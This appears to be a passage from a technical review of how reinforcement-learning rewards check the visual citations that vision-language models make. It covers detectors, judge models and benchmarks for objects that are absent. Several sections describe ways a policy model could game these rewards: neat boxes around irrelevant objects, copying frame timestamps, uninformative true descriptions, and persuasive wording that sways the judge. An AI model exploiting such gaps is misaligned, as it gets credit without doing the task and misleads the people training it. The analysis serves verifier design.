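Zhang and colleagues compare citations with stored masks that a model produced. To make the masks, one set of models answered questions about images, and another listed the objects that the correct answers had relied on. Each object got a name and context, such as "red car" and "near the entrance", to distinguish it from similar objects. A vision-language model then prompted SAM 3, a mask model that accepts short noun phrases, and chose among the candidate masks. It could retry with a different phrase or report that it had found nothing, but it couldn't write coordinates itself. This produced 72,381 pseudo-references for 19,909 examples.

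During training, a small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, matches the citations in a response to these stored objects by reading each citation's name and the text near it. In the version with boxes, the score for an object is the IoU between the area that all its predicted boxes cover and the area of all its reference boxes. In the version with points, each point can count for only one mask and each mask for only one point. With TP for the masks that get a point, FP for points left over and FN for masks left over, the score is

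$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

The final score is the mean over the stored objects, and an object that the response never cites scores 0.

The two identical cups show what one-to-one matching adds. Suppose the task is to point at every cup, and the cups are 100 pixels apart. The figures for *PointRL* are for its basic reward, before some further caps:

| Response | Argos, using only the left cup | Argos, using both cups | *PointRL* | Zhang and colleagues |
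|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point on each cup | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One point, on the left cup | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Two points on the left cup, 3 pixels apart | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Only the two methods with stored references rank the correct response first, because the reference includes the number of cups. Argos tests each point separately.

The ranking reverses for the invented wooden spoon. Zhang and colleagues deliberately ignore citations that match no stored object, because their list of objects is incomplete and the policy model may find other useful evidence. The spoon therefore doesn't lower the response's score, although the total number of citations is limited. Argos does lower the score for it, provided the detector works. A verifier could run both tests, using stored references to find what the response left out and a detector to check what it added.

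### What the rewards achieved

On Point-Bench, a set of 982 pointing tasks, training with *PointRL* raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B from 56.11% to 65.58%. The benchmark is stricter than the training reward, since a point must land inside the mask and a set of points must also contain the right number. Accuracy rose by 13 percentage points on counting but only 2 on spatial relations. A smaller, 2-billion-parameter model improved from 25.25% to 56.82%.

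These comparisons are between a model before and after the whole training process, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward. Training the 4B model with different rewards comes closer to isolating it. Rewarding distance alone gave 60.18%, adding coverage of the targets gave 62.42%, and the complete reward gave 65.58%. Each figure comes from one trained model, and the researchers warn against reading much into small differences. Still, as the cup example would lead us to expect, scores were higher when the reward checked the whole set of points than when it checked each point separately.

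Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct comparison, training models with and without the grounding reward and testing whether they answered questions correctly. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The first two benchmarks test counting and the rest test spatial reasoning:

| Benchmark | Boxes, no grounding reward | Boxes, with it | Points, no grounding reward | Points, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
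| TallyBench | 37.24 | 38.81 | 39.03 | 39.31 |
| CountQA | 10.73 | 11.19 | 12.34 | 11.65 |
| VSR | 66.82 | 68.08 | 65.38 | 64.67 |
| EmbSpatial | 57.62 | 59.93 | 60.25 | 60.88 |
| SpatialMQA | 37.64 | 38.68 | 39.13 | 39.01 |
| MultihopSpatial | 34.89 | 37.68 | 37.03 | 37.01 |

The reward for boxes helped on all six, by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The reward for points made no clear difference. All six gains come from the same pair of trained models, so one lucky training run could have produced several of them.

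Zhang and colleagues suggest that the point reward was too coarse to learn from. That fits with *PointRL* getting good results from partial credit, but one study tested whether models point accurately and the other whether they answer correctly. A model can get better at pointing without getting better at answering. The models trained with points may also have had less to gain, because even without the reward they beat the ones trained with boxes on five of the six benchmarks.

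Other methods try to make points reflect an object's size. *GenSeg-R1* (2026) gives SAM-2 the box and points that a policy model predicts, then compares the resulting mask with the annotated one. If a point on a jeep's tyre led SAM-2 to mark only the tyre, it would score badly as a citation for the whole jeep. This requires running SAM-2 for every response, so the paper also describes a version that needs less compute, which checks whether the box has an IoU above 0.5 and whether the points are close enough. *Grounding Everything in Tokens for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) has the model place several points on an object and rewards both the share that land inside the annotated mask and how well they are spread.

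### SER: asking a judge about the region

Semantic Evidence Reward, or SER, is the method that Xia and colleagues built around a judge. While reasoning about a video, the policy model writes claims that each consist of an object phrase, a box and a time. A claim might place "diced tomatoes" in a box from (390, 280) to (450, 320) at 24.3 seconds. SER scores it as follows:

1. It finds the sampled frame closest to the cited time, here the one at 24 seconds.
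2. It makes two pictures from that frame. One is the whole frame with the box drawn in red, and the other is a crop of the box, widened by 8% to allow for small errors at the edge.
3. It asks a judge, InternVL3-8B, to grade how relevant the region is to the answer. With each request the judge receives both pictures, the question, the reference answer, the policy model's whole response and the object phrase.
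4. It asks the same judge, in a separate request, to grade how well the box fits the object.
5. It multiplies the two grades by each other and by a weight for the cited time.

The judge must reply with one letter, which SER converts into a number:

| Grade | Score | Relevance | Quality of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | Exactly the evidence the answer needs | Tight and complete |
| B | 0.82 | Involved in the scene, but not the main target | Slightly loose or slightly cut off |
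| C | 0.55 | The right kind of object, but the wrong one | Much too large, or missing important parts |
| D | 0.18 | Background | Very poor |
| E | 0 | Irrelevant | Completely wrong |

If $r_i$ is the relevance of claim $i$, $\ell_i$ the quality of its box and $\omega_i$ the time weight, the score for a response with a set of claims $C$ is

$$R_{\text{SER}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \omega_i \, r_i \, \ell_i$$

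To save computation, SER grades only the first three valid claims in each response. A single question can still take 24 requests, because it has four responses and each claim takes two requests.

Suppose the judge gives a claim that cites the tomatoes an A for relevance and a B for the box. With a time weight of 0.99, the claim scores 0.81. A second claim, which cites the cook, gets a B for relevance and an A for the box, and scores 0.82. A third has a perfect box around a clock on the wall, but scores 0.18 because the clock is background. The mean score of the three claims is 0.60.

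The clock example shows why SER multiplies the grades. If it averaged them, the claim would score 0.59, and the policy model could get more than half the credit by drawing neat boxes around whatever is easiest to outline. With multiplication, a low grade on either question makes the whole score low.

It works less well against boxes that are too large, which Xia and colleagues also wanted to discourage. A box around the entire frame contains the tomatoes, so the judge might give it an A for relevance. The instructions assign a C to a box that is much larger than its target, which makes the product 0.55, even though the box's IoU with the tomatoes would be about 0.01. The grading scheme allows this score, but only a test would show whether the judge would give it.

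Grading at most three claims and averaging their scores also leaves gaps. Claims the policy model makes after the third graded one don't affect the score, and one safe claim scores higher than the same claim followed by two riskier ones.

SER also differs from the other two tests in scoring whether the cited evidence is relevant to the question. A point in Argos passes if the object is where the response puts it, even if the object is irrelevant. In SER, a perfectly accurate citation of the irrelevant clock earns almost nothing. This encourages the policy model to cite evidence that bears on the answer, but it means that a low score doesn't necessarily indicate a false claim. Some false claims also score higher than accurate ones. If the question is about the man in the red shirt and the box is drawn neatly around a man in blue, the claim gets a C and an A, or 0.55, three times the score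 of the accurate clock citation.

### SER's results

Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SER and tested it mainly on V-STAR, a benchmark of 2,094 videos that asks what happened, when and where. It asks in two orders, with the time before the location or after it. The closest competitor was Open-o3-Video, a model that also cites times and boxes but learned from detailed annotations of them:

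| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open-o3-Video | With SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 33.5 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Overlap in time, time first | 15.4 | 24.5 | 27.9 |
| Overlap of boxes, time first | 17.0 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Overlap of boxes, location first | 2.5 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Plain average over both orders | 19.3 | 33.7 | 35.7 |

The paper's headline figure is a gain of 3.0 points over Open-o3-Video, from 46.6 to 49.6, on a logarithmic average. This average isn't a percentage, and it rises faster the higher a score already is. On the plain average the gain is 2.0 points. The trained model got the answer, time and location all correct on 18.3% of questions when it gave the time first, and on 7.4% when it gave the location first. On seven measures from other video benchmarks, it beat Open-o3-Video on four and lost on three, by less than a percentage point each time.

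The judge does seem to have improved the boxes. When Xia and colleagues removed the judge but kept the rewards for correct answers and valid formatting, overlap fell from 30.7 to 12.4, below the untrained model's 17.0. Correct answers fell only from 61.6% to 60.0%, so the policy model could answer nearly as well while citing much worse locations. Removing the formatting reward but keeping the judge lowered overlap to 10.6, because the model often failed to write claims that SER could read.

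The paper presents SER as a way to train on ordinary questions and answers, without annotated boxes, but most of its training data came from datasets for locating things in time, in space or both. Only about 13,000 of some 56,000 samples were general questions about videos. Where reference times or boxes existed, overlap with them counted towards the reward for the final answer, which had four times the weight of the judge's score. The experiment shows that a judge adds a lot to training with annotations, but not that a judge can replace them.

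### A judge that knows the answer

A judge that is given the reference answer only has to check whether one region supports that answer, without processing the video or solving the problem. A fairly small model can do this, and Xia and colleagues argue that this setup makes the reward more stable.

The answer could bias what the judge reports is in the crop. Suppose the crop shows a blurred red heap. Given only the object phrase, the judge might not be able to tell whether the heap is tomatoes or peppers. Adding "Reference answer: diced tomatoes" to the prompt makes it more likely to choose tomatoes, even though the image is no clearer. The judge also receives the policy model's whole response, which may state confidently that the box contains tomatoes. Part of the grade can then depend on the text, and training would reward the policy model for persuasive wording as well as for accurate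 boxes.

One could measure this by giving the judge the same crop with "diced peppers" as the reference answer, or with no answer, and counting how often the grade changes. For a clear picture of tomatoes, the relevance grade should drop when the answer is wrong. For the blurred heap, a high grade under both answers would mean that the grade depended mostly on the prompt. Xia and colleagues varied the parts of the reward and tried a second judge, but they didn't vary the information the judge receives. The human raters they compared with the judge also had the reference answer, so good agreement wouldn't rule out the problem.

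A verifier could easily hide the answer from the judge for the box grade, because how well a rectangle fits the tomatoes doesn't depend on the question. Hiding the answer is harder for the relevance grade, which depends on what the evidence is supposed to support. The verifier could first request a description of the crop without giving the answer, then compare the description with the answer. This would add another request for every claim.

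### What the time weight measures

The formula for the time weight looks like a penalty for citing the wrong moment:

$$\omega_i = e^{-d_i^2/8}$$

$d_i$ is the gap in seconds between the time the policy model cites and the nearest frame sampled from the video. The calculation doesn't use the time at which the event occurs. The weight therefore measures whether the policy model cited a moment for which it was given a frame. Xia and colleagues explain in an appendix that this is intentional, because a model that describes what happened between two frames is describing something that isn't in its input.

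The cooking video has one frame per second, so every moment in it is within half a second of a frame and the weight never drops below 0.97. A claim that the tomatoes are in the pan at 3 seconds gets a weight of 1, even though they go in much later. If 16 frames cover a two-minute video, they are about 8 seconds apart, and a claim halfway between two of them gets a weight of only 0.14, even if it is correct to the second. In either video, the policy model can get the full weight by copying the timestamp of any frame it received.

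The judge catches some errors that the weight misses. The frame from 3 seconds shows no tomatoes, so the judge gives it a low grade. This check fails when the object is visible throughout the video. If the question is what the cook does after adding the tomatoes, a box around the cook is equally tight at 3 seconds and at 30, and a single still frame may not show which action is under way. The judge can confirm that the cook is in the box, but has little basis for deciding whether this is the right moment.

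The benchmark results are at least consistent with this weakness. On V-STAR's videos of more than a minute, the model trained with SER had a box overlap of 31.5, as good as on short videos. But its overlap in time fell from 28.8 on short videos to 5.4 on these, and its share of correct answers fell from 63.5% to 22.0%. Xia and colleagues attribute the drop to the model having only 16 frames to search. That is probably the main cause, since a model can't find an event that falls between its frames. But the time weight could not have taught the model to search better, because it gives the same credit for every frame.

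## When the named object is not in the image

The cooking response mentions a wooden spoon that is not in frame 12. This error lowers its score only if the detector finds nothing when it searches the frame for "wooden spoon". The detector may instead return a box around the closest match, the metal tongs. The policy model mistook the tongs for a spoon, so its point is also on them. The point then passes, and the response is scored as if the spoon were there.

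This happens only if the detector draws a box around a look-alike of the absent object and the policy model's point falls on that same look-alike.

### How often detectors find absent objects

An open-vocabulary detector scores many candidate boxes by how well each one matches the phrase, and a program keeps the boxes that score above a threshold. The scores measure resemblance, so if the phrase is "spoon" and the image has no spoon, an object that looks enough like one can still score above the threshold.

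Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, paired 2,098 descriptions of objects with the wrong photographs to measure how often Grounding DINO returns a box for an absent object. They had tuned the threshold for the best overall accuracy on a set where 30% of the descriptions matched nothing in the picture. Grounding DINO still returned a box for 53% of the absent objects. The rate was 44% when the photograph contained no object of the same category and 81% when it contained one, such as a different dog from the one described. Some of the 81% is probably labelling error, because a few of the wrong photographs contained a matching object.

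Simple object names are easier for a detector to check. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether everyday objects such as a bottle are in a photograph, the same detector and threshold were right 75% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Whether a false detection becomes a false pass depends on the kind of mistake the policy model made. If it invented a spoon on an empty stretch of worktop, any box the detector returns is probably somewhere else, and the point fails. If it mistook tongs for a spoon, the detector is likely to box the tongs too, and the point passes. Suppose the detector returns a box for 45% of invented objects, and the point lands on the mask in 5% of those cases. About 2% of inventions then pass. If the detector returns a box for 80% of misread objects, and the point lands on the mask in 90% of those cases, 72% pass. Withholding the cited coordinates from the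 detector, as Argos does, therefore protects well against invention but not against misreading.

### Removed parts

Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, tested detectors on objects that lack an essential part. They started with 175 real photographs and erased one part at a time, such as a kettle's spout or a bicycle's handlebar, to make 452 pairs of original and edited images. Three detectors then searched both images in each pair for the part by name. The last two columns give the share of images in which each detector reported the part at its default threshold:

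| Detector | AUROC | Originals (%) | Edited images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 0.635 | 85.8 | 74.1 |
| YOLOE | 0.593 | 16.6 | 9.5 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.490 | 90.0 | 89.2 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen original image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Grounding DINO gave almost the same results whether or not the part was there. YOLOE rarely reported a removed part, but it also missed five out of six parts that were there.

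A missing part is harder for a detector than a missing object because the rest of the object is still in the picture. Asked for a missing handlebar, a detector may box the whole bicycle. These figures therefore probably overstate how often a detector would box a whole object, such as a spoon, that is not in the frame. They better represent claims about parts, which are common when a response describes an object's state.

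### Descriptions with a false detail

A response can also name an object that nearly matches one in the image. *GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes 201 such cases among its 1,005 descriptions of objects in photographs. One describes a light-haired child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the only light-haired child in a white shirt in the photograph has short sleeves and blue shorts. Models were instructed to give a box, or "null" if nothing matched.

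When answering without a reasoning stage, 16 of 25 vision-language models from 2025 never rejected a false description. The best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, rejected 7.0% of them. Reasoning before answering helped a little, with Qwen3-VL-32B reaching 9.5%. In one response about a child, the model noted in its reasoning that the sleeves and trousers didn't match the description and that the description might contain an error, but it still drew a box around the child.

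People did much better. Human annotators judged 100 of the items, 51 of which had false descriptions, and were right 91% of the time. The published figures imply that they rejected 45 of the 51. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the people only had to accept or reject each description, and about half were false. But when Ma and colleagues asked two smaller models a similar yes/no question, they rejected only 22% and 17% of the false descriptions, so the easier task doesn't explain most of the gap, at least for models of that size.

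This matters for verifiers because some of their grounding models are themselves vision-language models. Argos, for example, uses a pointing model for charts and screenshots. If that model always returns a location, a wrong label on a chart can pass the check in the same way as the spoon.

### A benchmark that Grounding DINO helped to build

GroundingME is less suitable for testing Grounding DINO because, as Ma and colleagues report, 654 of its 804 reference boxes began as that detector's output, which annotators then corrected. People drew the other 150 from scratch. Grounding DINO's candidate boxes covered 85% of the objects in the first group and 56% of those in the second.

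Some of that difference comes from the images, because all the hand-drawn boxes are on very large photographs, where Li and colleagues looked for tiny objects. But there is also a selection effect that leaves many of the detector's worst failures out of the benchmark. In the photographs where the detector ran first, an object it missed never got a box or a description.

GroundingME probably overstates Grounding DINO's accuracy on objects that are present and understates it on absent ones. Annotators wrote the descriptions of absent objects by altering descriptions of boxes that Grounding DINO had drawn, so most of these images should contain a look-alike that the detector has already found. Its false-detection rate on them would therefore probably be higher than its rate for absent objects in general.

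The full description didn't help the detector choose between objects. With it, the highest-scoring box was right for only 5.6% of the objects that were present. A verifier that passes long labels to a detector will probably reject accurate citations as well as accept false ones.

### Phrases taken from reasoning

The labels in these tests came from people or from image descriptions. In *v1*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) used phrases that a language model had extracted from written reasoning, which are closer to what a verifier receives. They needed boxes for phrases such as "angle ABC" and "bar for Grace" to build a training set about mathematical figures and charts. Three annotators rated the boxes for 100 examples and judged 29.3% of Grounding DINO's regions correct, compared with 83.3% for a method based on the attention patterns of a vision-language model.

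Most of the things named were presumably in the picture, so this is evidence of wrong boxes, not of false detections. It also comes from diagrams, for which Argos doesn't use a detector. But many of Grounding DINO's boxes were apparently much too large, which could let points on the wrong part of the figure pass. The annotators said that 47.3% of the boxes included all the relevant content, well above the share they called correct, and that only 19.0% were tight.

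### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an object is real once its citation has passed. In terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{absent})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{absent})}$$

Suppose that 80 out of 100 objects named by a policy model are real, and that real objects pass 90% of the time. Then 72 real objects pass. If absent objects pass 10% of the time, 2 of the 20 get through, and a pass means a 97% chance that the object is real (72 out of 74). If they pass 40% of the time, 8 get through and the chance is 90%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, again with invented rates:

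| Share of named objects that are real | Real, given a pass (absent objects pass 10%) | Real, given a pass (absent objects pass 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 69% |
| 20% | 69% | 36% |

The top row looks reassuring mainly because most of the named objects were in the image. The lower rows apply to the claims that most need checking, such as those about small or blurred objects, which the policy model often gets wrong. For these claims, a 40% false-pass rate leaves a lot of doubt about whether the object is there.

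The last fraction in the formula measures how much the check contributes, and a value of 1 means that a pass provides no information. The fraction is 9 when absent objects pass 10% of the time and 2.25 when they pass 40% of the time. For the removed parts in MissingBench-Verified, it is 1.2 for OWLv2 and 1.0 for Grounding DINO if any reported box counts as a pass.

### Thresholds and presence scores

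A higher confidence threshold helps only if present objects score higher than absent ones, and present parts score hardly any higher than removed ones. A threshold that kept 95% of the present parts would reject about 11% of the removed ones with OWLv2 and 6% with Grounding DINO. In Ma and colleagues' test with mismatched photographs, the tuned threshold rejected 47% of the absent objects and lowered the share of present objects with a correct box from 78% to 73%.

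SAM 3, the mask model that Zhang and colleagues used to make their pseudo-references, scores whether an object is present separately from where it is. It estimates the probability that the phrase matches anything in the image, called the presence score, and multiplies each candidate's score by it. A low presence score lowers every candidate's score, so the tongs could be the best match for "wooden spoon" and still get no mask.

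Such a score depends on the absent objects the model saw in training. In *HKVLM*, Ma (2026) trained a small network to decide from the outputs of a frozen detector and a frozen vision-language model whether a described object is in the image. If it decides the object is absent, the system returns no box. Ma also proved that such a veto can never raise accuracy on objects that are present, since it can discard a correct box but can't fix a wrong one.

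The later study by Ma and colleagues compared this trained check with the detector's threshold and with a plain yes/no question to the vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows the percentage of absent objects that each method rejected:

| What the description gets wrong | Detector threshold | Trained check | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| It belongs to another photograph | 47 | 96 | 97 |
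| The same, with an object of that category present | 19 | 87 | 91 |
| One attribute, such as a colour | not tested | 38 | 87 |
| Nothing matches (RefBench-PRO, a reasoning benchmark) | 13 | 27 | 57 |
| A subtle detail (GroundingME) | not tested | 27 | 22 |

The trained check did well on mismatched photographs, the kind of example it was trained on, and poorly on everything else. It also made little use of the region it was meant to judge. A simple classifier given only the vision-language model's internal state performed as well. The check can therefore suggest that a spoon is somewhere in the frame, but it can't confirm that the spoon is at (590, 340).

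Training the grounding model itself to refuse has a similar limit. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 30,000 examples, two-thirds of which had descriptions altered to match nothing in the image. The model's rejection rate rose from 30.5% to 97.3% on new descriptions altered in the same way, but only from 0% to 27.9% on GroundingME. Its accuracy on GroundingME's other items fell from 38.8% to 25.5%, a serious loss for a model that also has to locate real objects.

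### Asking a judge first

The yes/no question was the best of the three methods in four of the five rows and needs no training. A verifier could ask the judge "Is there a wooden spoon in this image?" and run the detector only if the answer is yes. This should work fairly well for whole everyday objects. On the hardest part of POPE, where the absent objects often appear alongside those in the picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered yes for 4.9% of absent objects. But it answered yes for only 77.7% of present objects, so the verifier would reject many accurate citations.

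A larger share of accurate citations can be lost when the labels are complicated. In the Ref-Adv-s benchmark, every described object is present in the image among similar ones, but asking the same question led to 38% of the descriptions being rejected, including half of those that contained a negation.

Larger and newer models still struggle with missing parts. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues asked nine models whether the named part was visible, hard to see or not visible. The models were right on 94% to 100% of the original images but only 40% to 70% of the edited ones, while three annotators, scored individually, were right on 98%. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, at 70.1%, followed by Qwen3.8 Omni Flash at 60.4%. All nine models missed the same 73 items. The annotators' score is slightly inflated because their answers decided which images were sent back for re-editing, but that can't account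 for a gap this large.

To test whether naming the part suggested the answer, the researchers also had five of the models list every part they could see. After the researchers corrected for parts that the models left out even when they were present, the detection rates were 40% to 67%, about the same as before. Hiding the label from the judge would therefore do little to improve a verifier.

The wording of the prompt made more difference. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly reported 29.4% of the removed parts as missing with the standard prompt, and 45.6% when the prompt told it to be a careful visual inspector and work step by step. It also wrongly reported 7.5% of the present parts as missing. When the model answered immediately, the probability it gave to "not visible" separated original from edited images with an AUROC of 0.82, well above any of the detectors. This suggests that a verifier should use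 the judge's probability, with a threshold tuned on known cases, instead of its written verdict.

Luo and colleagues improved judges' accuracy by telling them that a detector had not found the part, but this is less promising than it sounds because the reports were simulated and always true. The average share of correct answers on edited images rose from 50.6% to 57.7% with the report, and to 66.1% when the report came after the judge's first answer, along with a request to reconsider. At its default threshold, the real Grounding DINO would have reported no detection for only 10.8% of the edited images. It would have wrongly reported a detection for the rest, and the researchers didn't test whether these false reports make a judge less accurate.

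The judge can instead come after the detector. *No Labels, No Problem* (2025) lowers Grounding DINO's threshold so that it returns too many boxes, then has GPT-5-mini discard the wrong and duplicate ones. The paper uses this method to make training data and shows cases where the filter keeps wrong boxes or fails in other ways.

Requiring both models to agree, whichever runs first, helps only to the extent that the detector can distinguish present parts from absent ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 29.9% of the removed parts. If its errors were independent of Grounding DINO's, also requiring a detection would lower that to 27%, but the share of present parts that passed would fall from 97% to 87%. The detector is still needed to check the location, but for removed parts, nearly all the evidence about whether the part exists would come from Gemini.

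## Checking a description of a single frame

The cooking response gives coordinates for the onions and the spoon, but only a frame number for the bowl: "In frame 20 the cook is holding a red bowl." Argos sends such descriptions to a judge instead of a detector.

GPT-4o has already copied the description and its frame number or time from the response. Argos fetches that frame and sends it with the description to GLM-4.5V, which returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the response gives only a time, the verifier has to find the frame closest to it. Tan and colleagues used at most 32 frames per video. In a ten-minute video, those frames are about 19 seconds apart, so the closest one may show a different scene.

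The judge doesn't receive the question, the reference answer or the rest of the response, so only the wording of the description can influence its grade. The judge in SER receives all three, and any of them could influence its grade.

### What the prompt asks for

The prompt defines two scores. A description gets 1 if the frame clearly supports all its "key claims" and contradicts nothing in it. It gets 0 if the frame contradicts it or if it refers to things that aren't visible. GLM-4.5V must judge the description from this frame alone. If the cook's arm hides the bowl in frame 20, a description that mentions the bowl gets 0, even if frames 19 and 21 show the bowl clearly.

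The judge must also ignore timestamps and frame numbers in the description, since a still picture can't confirm them. For a relation such as "near the closet door", both things must be visible and the relation must be plausible. The prompt calls for a conservative verdict when the evidence is unclear.

Some descriptions fit the definitions of both 1 and 0. Suppose the response says that the cook is holding a red bowl of tomatoes, but the side of the bowl hides its contents. The frame supports the main claim and contradicts nothing, which fits 1, but the tomatoes aren't visible, which fits 0. The judge has to decide whether the tomatoes are a key claim. A true statement of absence, such as "there is no spoon next to the stove", also refers to something that isn't visible. A judge that followed the prompt literally would fail it, though a capable judge would probably pass it.

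The check also has a gap for actions, because the judge is instructed to focus on objects, attributes and spatial relations. A frame showing a spoon in the pan fits "the cook is stirring the onions", but it could look the same if the cook had stopped stirring.

The output format doesn't match the instructions either. The prompt asks for 0.0 or 1.0, but the reply template allows any number from 0 to 1. Tan and colleagues call the score binary and don't explain what happens if the judge returns 0.8. Argos could use the 0.8 unchanged, round it up to 1, or count anything below 1 as a failure.

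### Four hard descriptions

Suppose the response describes frame 20 in more detail, as a cook with glasses and a green apron standing at the stove and holding a red bowl. Four of the five details are true, but the apron is blue. Under the prompt's rules, this description scores 0, the same as "a dog is asleep on the counter".

All-or-nothing scoring penalises detail. If a policy model gets each detail right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, longer descriptions fail much more often. Atomic scoring, which checks each detail separately and averages the results, doesn't have this effect:

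| Details in the description | Average score, all-or-nothing | Average score, atomic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Atomic scoring is probably better for training because it separates a nearly correct description from an invented one, but it needs some protection against responses that add easy claims to raise the average. Argos already gives partial credit if the policy model writes the five details as five sentences that each cite frame 20. The same content then averages 0.8 instead of 0, so the score depends partly on how the model splits the description into sentences.

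Some methods compromise between the two. *FVScore* (2026), a method for evaluating videos, has a judge rate each statement from 0 to 1 and lower the rating in proportion to the missing details. The wrong apron could give the description a score anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on whether the judge treats it as a key or minor detail. *VisExMEM* (2026) compares its own metric with a procedure in which a general vision-language model splits an image caption into claims, scores each one and then chooses the overall score itself. One serious error can then outweigh several trivial correct claims, but the overall score is less predictable.

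The second hard case is a description that is true but uninformative, such as "In frame 20 a person is in a room". It scores 1 because the prompt doesn't require a description to be informative or relevant. A policy model could write it about almost any cooking video without using frame 20.

Argos tests the cited time indirectly, by fetching only the cited frame, but this doesn't work when the scene is static. If the cook holds the red bowl only in frames 18 to 22 of a 40-frame video, a description of this that cites a random frame passes 12.5% of the time. But if the description is "a pan is on the stove" and the pan never moves, the description passes whichever frame it cites, so the frame number goes untested. *FVScore* has its judge rate every statement against every keyframe, which would expose this problem. A verifier could use such ratings to give less credit for a description that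 fits every frame equally well.

The last case is text too small to read. A response might state that a jar in frame 20 is labelled "smoked paprika" when the letters are only a few pixels high. A conservative judge returns 0, although the description may well be correct, and the policy model may have read the label in another frame where the jar was closer. The judge gives the same score when the label is legible and the response misquotes it.

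### Checking sentences that cite nothing

Argos sends a description to the judge only if the response ties it to a frame or time. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, check every sentence of a model's reasoning about an image, whether or not it has a citation. Their judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, first describes the image. It then labels each sentence as perception if it describes the image, or as reasoning if it draws a conclusion, and marks each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful. The result is the unfaithful perception rate:

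$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{unfaithful sentences}}{\text{perception sentences}}$$

One false detail should make a whole sentence unfaithful, but the response still gets credit for its faithful sentences. Sentences of reasoning don't count, so false observations in them can go unchecked. For example, the judge may label "Since the cook has a wooden spoon, she is about to stir" as reasoning, even though its observation about the cook is false.

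The researchers compared several judges with people on 300 reasoning chains that a small model had written about maths, science and general questions. Two annotators, both authors of the paper, counted the perception sentences and the unfaithful sentences in each chain. The table shows how closely each judge's counts matched theirs, as an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Judge | Perception sentences | Unfaithful sentences |
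|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The stronger judges recognised observations well but were less reliable at finding the false ones. Claude 4 Sonnet's figure for unfaithful sentences ranged from 0.56 on ScienceQA (school science questions) to 0.82 on MMMU (university-level questions). Having the judge describe the image first raised its overall figure only from 0.66 to 0.69, and the figure fell to 0.65 when the judge also had to justify its labels. The researchers also tried adding bounding boxes from Grounding DINO to the prompt but dropped them because they were too noisy.

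These correlations compare counts, which is a weaker test than comparing verdicts on each sentence. In the paper's sample annotation, one sentence says that solution A has five particles and the next says that solution B has four. The annotator recorded two perception sentences, one of them unfaithful. A judge that flagged the wrong one would still match the annotator's counts exactly. Chains averaged only 0.6 unfaithful sentences, so roughly 40% or more had none, and much of the agreement could come from recognising those chains. A verifier for frame descriptions must identify which description is false, and the study doesn't measure how often the judge does this correctly.

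Uppaal and colleagues use a different prompt to repair reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks for the first unfaithful sentence, and the model that wrote it tries up to three times to correct it before continuing. Stopping at the first error makes sense because later sentences may build on it. But the prompt includes an instruction to ignore minor errors, so the green apron would probably pass if the question was about ingredients. The prompt would therefore be a poor way to score accuracy.

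The repairs lowered the unfaithful perception rate from 8.4% to 1.7% on MMVP, a benchmark of fine visual details. One Claude model found the errors and another measured the improvement, so shared blind spots could account for some of the gain. They probably aren't the main explanation, because the rate fell almost as far, to 2.1%, when Qwen2.5-VL-72B detected the errors instead. However, of 5,532 flagged sentences, the detector accepted only 38% after one rewrite and still rejected 40% after three.

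### Leaving out what the judge can't decide

A third verdict would help with the unreadable label. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (COCOT)*, prompt models to reason about social situations in stages, starting with a paragraph that may describe only what is visible. To check that paragraph, GPT-5.2 splits it into atomic claims and answers a question about each one, such as "Is X present in the image?", with yes, no or uncertain. The score leaves out the uncertain claims:

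$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{yes}}{\text{yes} + \text{no}}$$

The detailed description of the cook would get 0.8, and adding the unreadable label wouldn't change that. But leaving claims out can inflate this score, just as it can when a verifier drops uncheckable claims. Park and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5.2 was uncertain.

They also ran a check that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. A program extracted concrete nouns and noun phrases from the paragraph, and Grounding DINO searched the image for each one. A phrase passed if any box had a confidence above 0.30. The table gives both results in per cent, from 200 responses per row. VAGUE tests whether models understand ambiguous remarks about a picture, and MoMentS uses video frames of social interactions:

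| Model and benchmark | Claims supported, according to GPT-5.2 | Phrases found by Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, VAGUE | 91.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VAGUE | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o, MoMentS | 88.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MoMentS | 88.1 | 71.8 |

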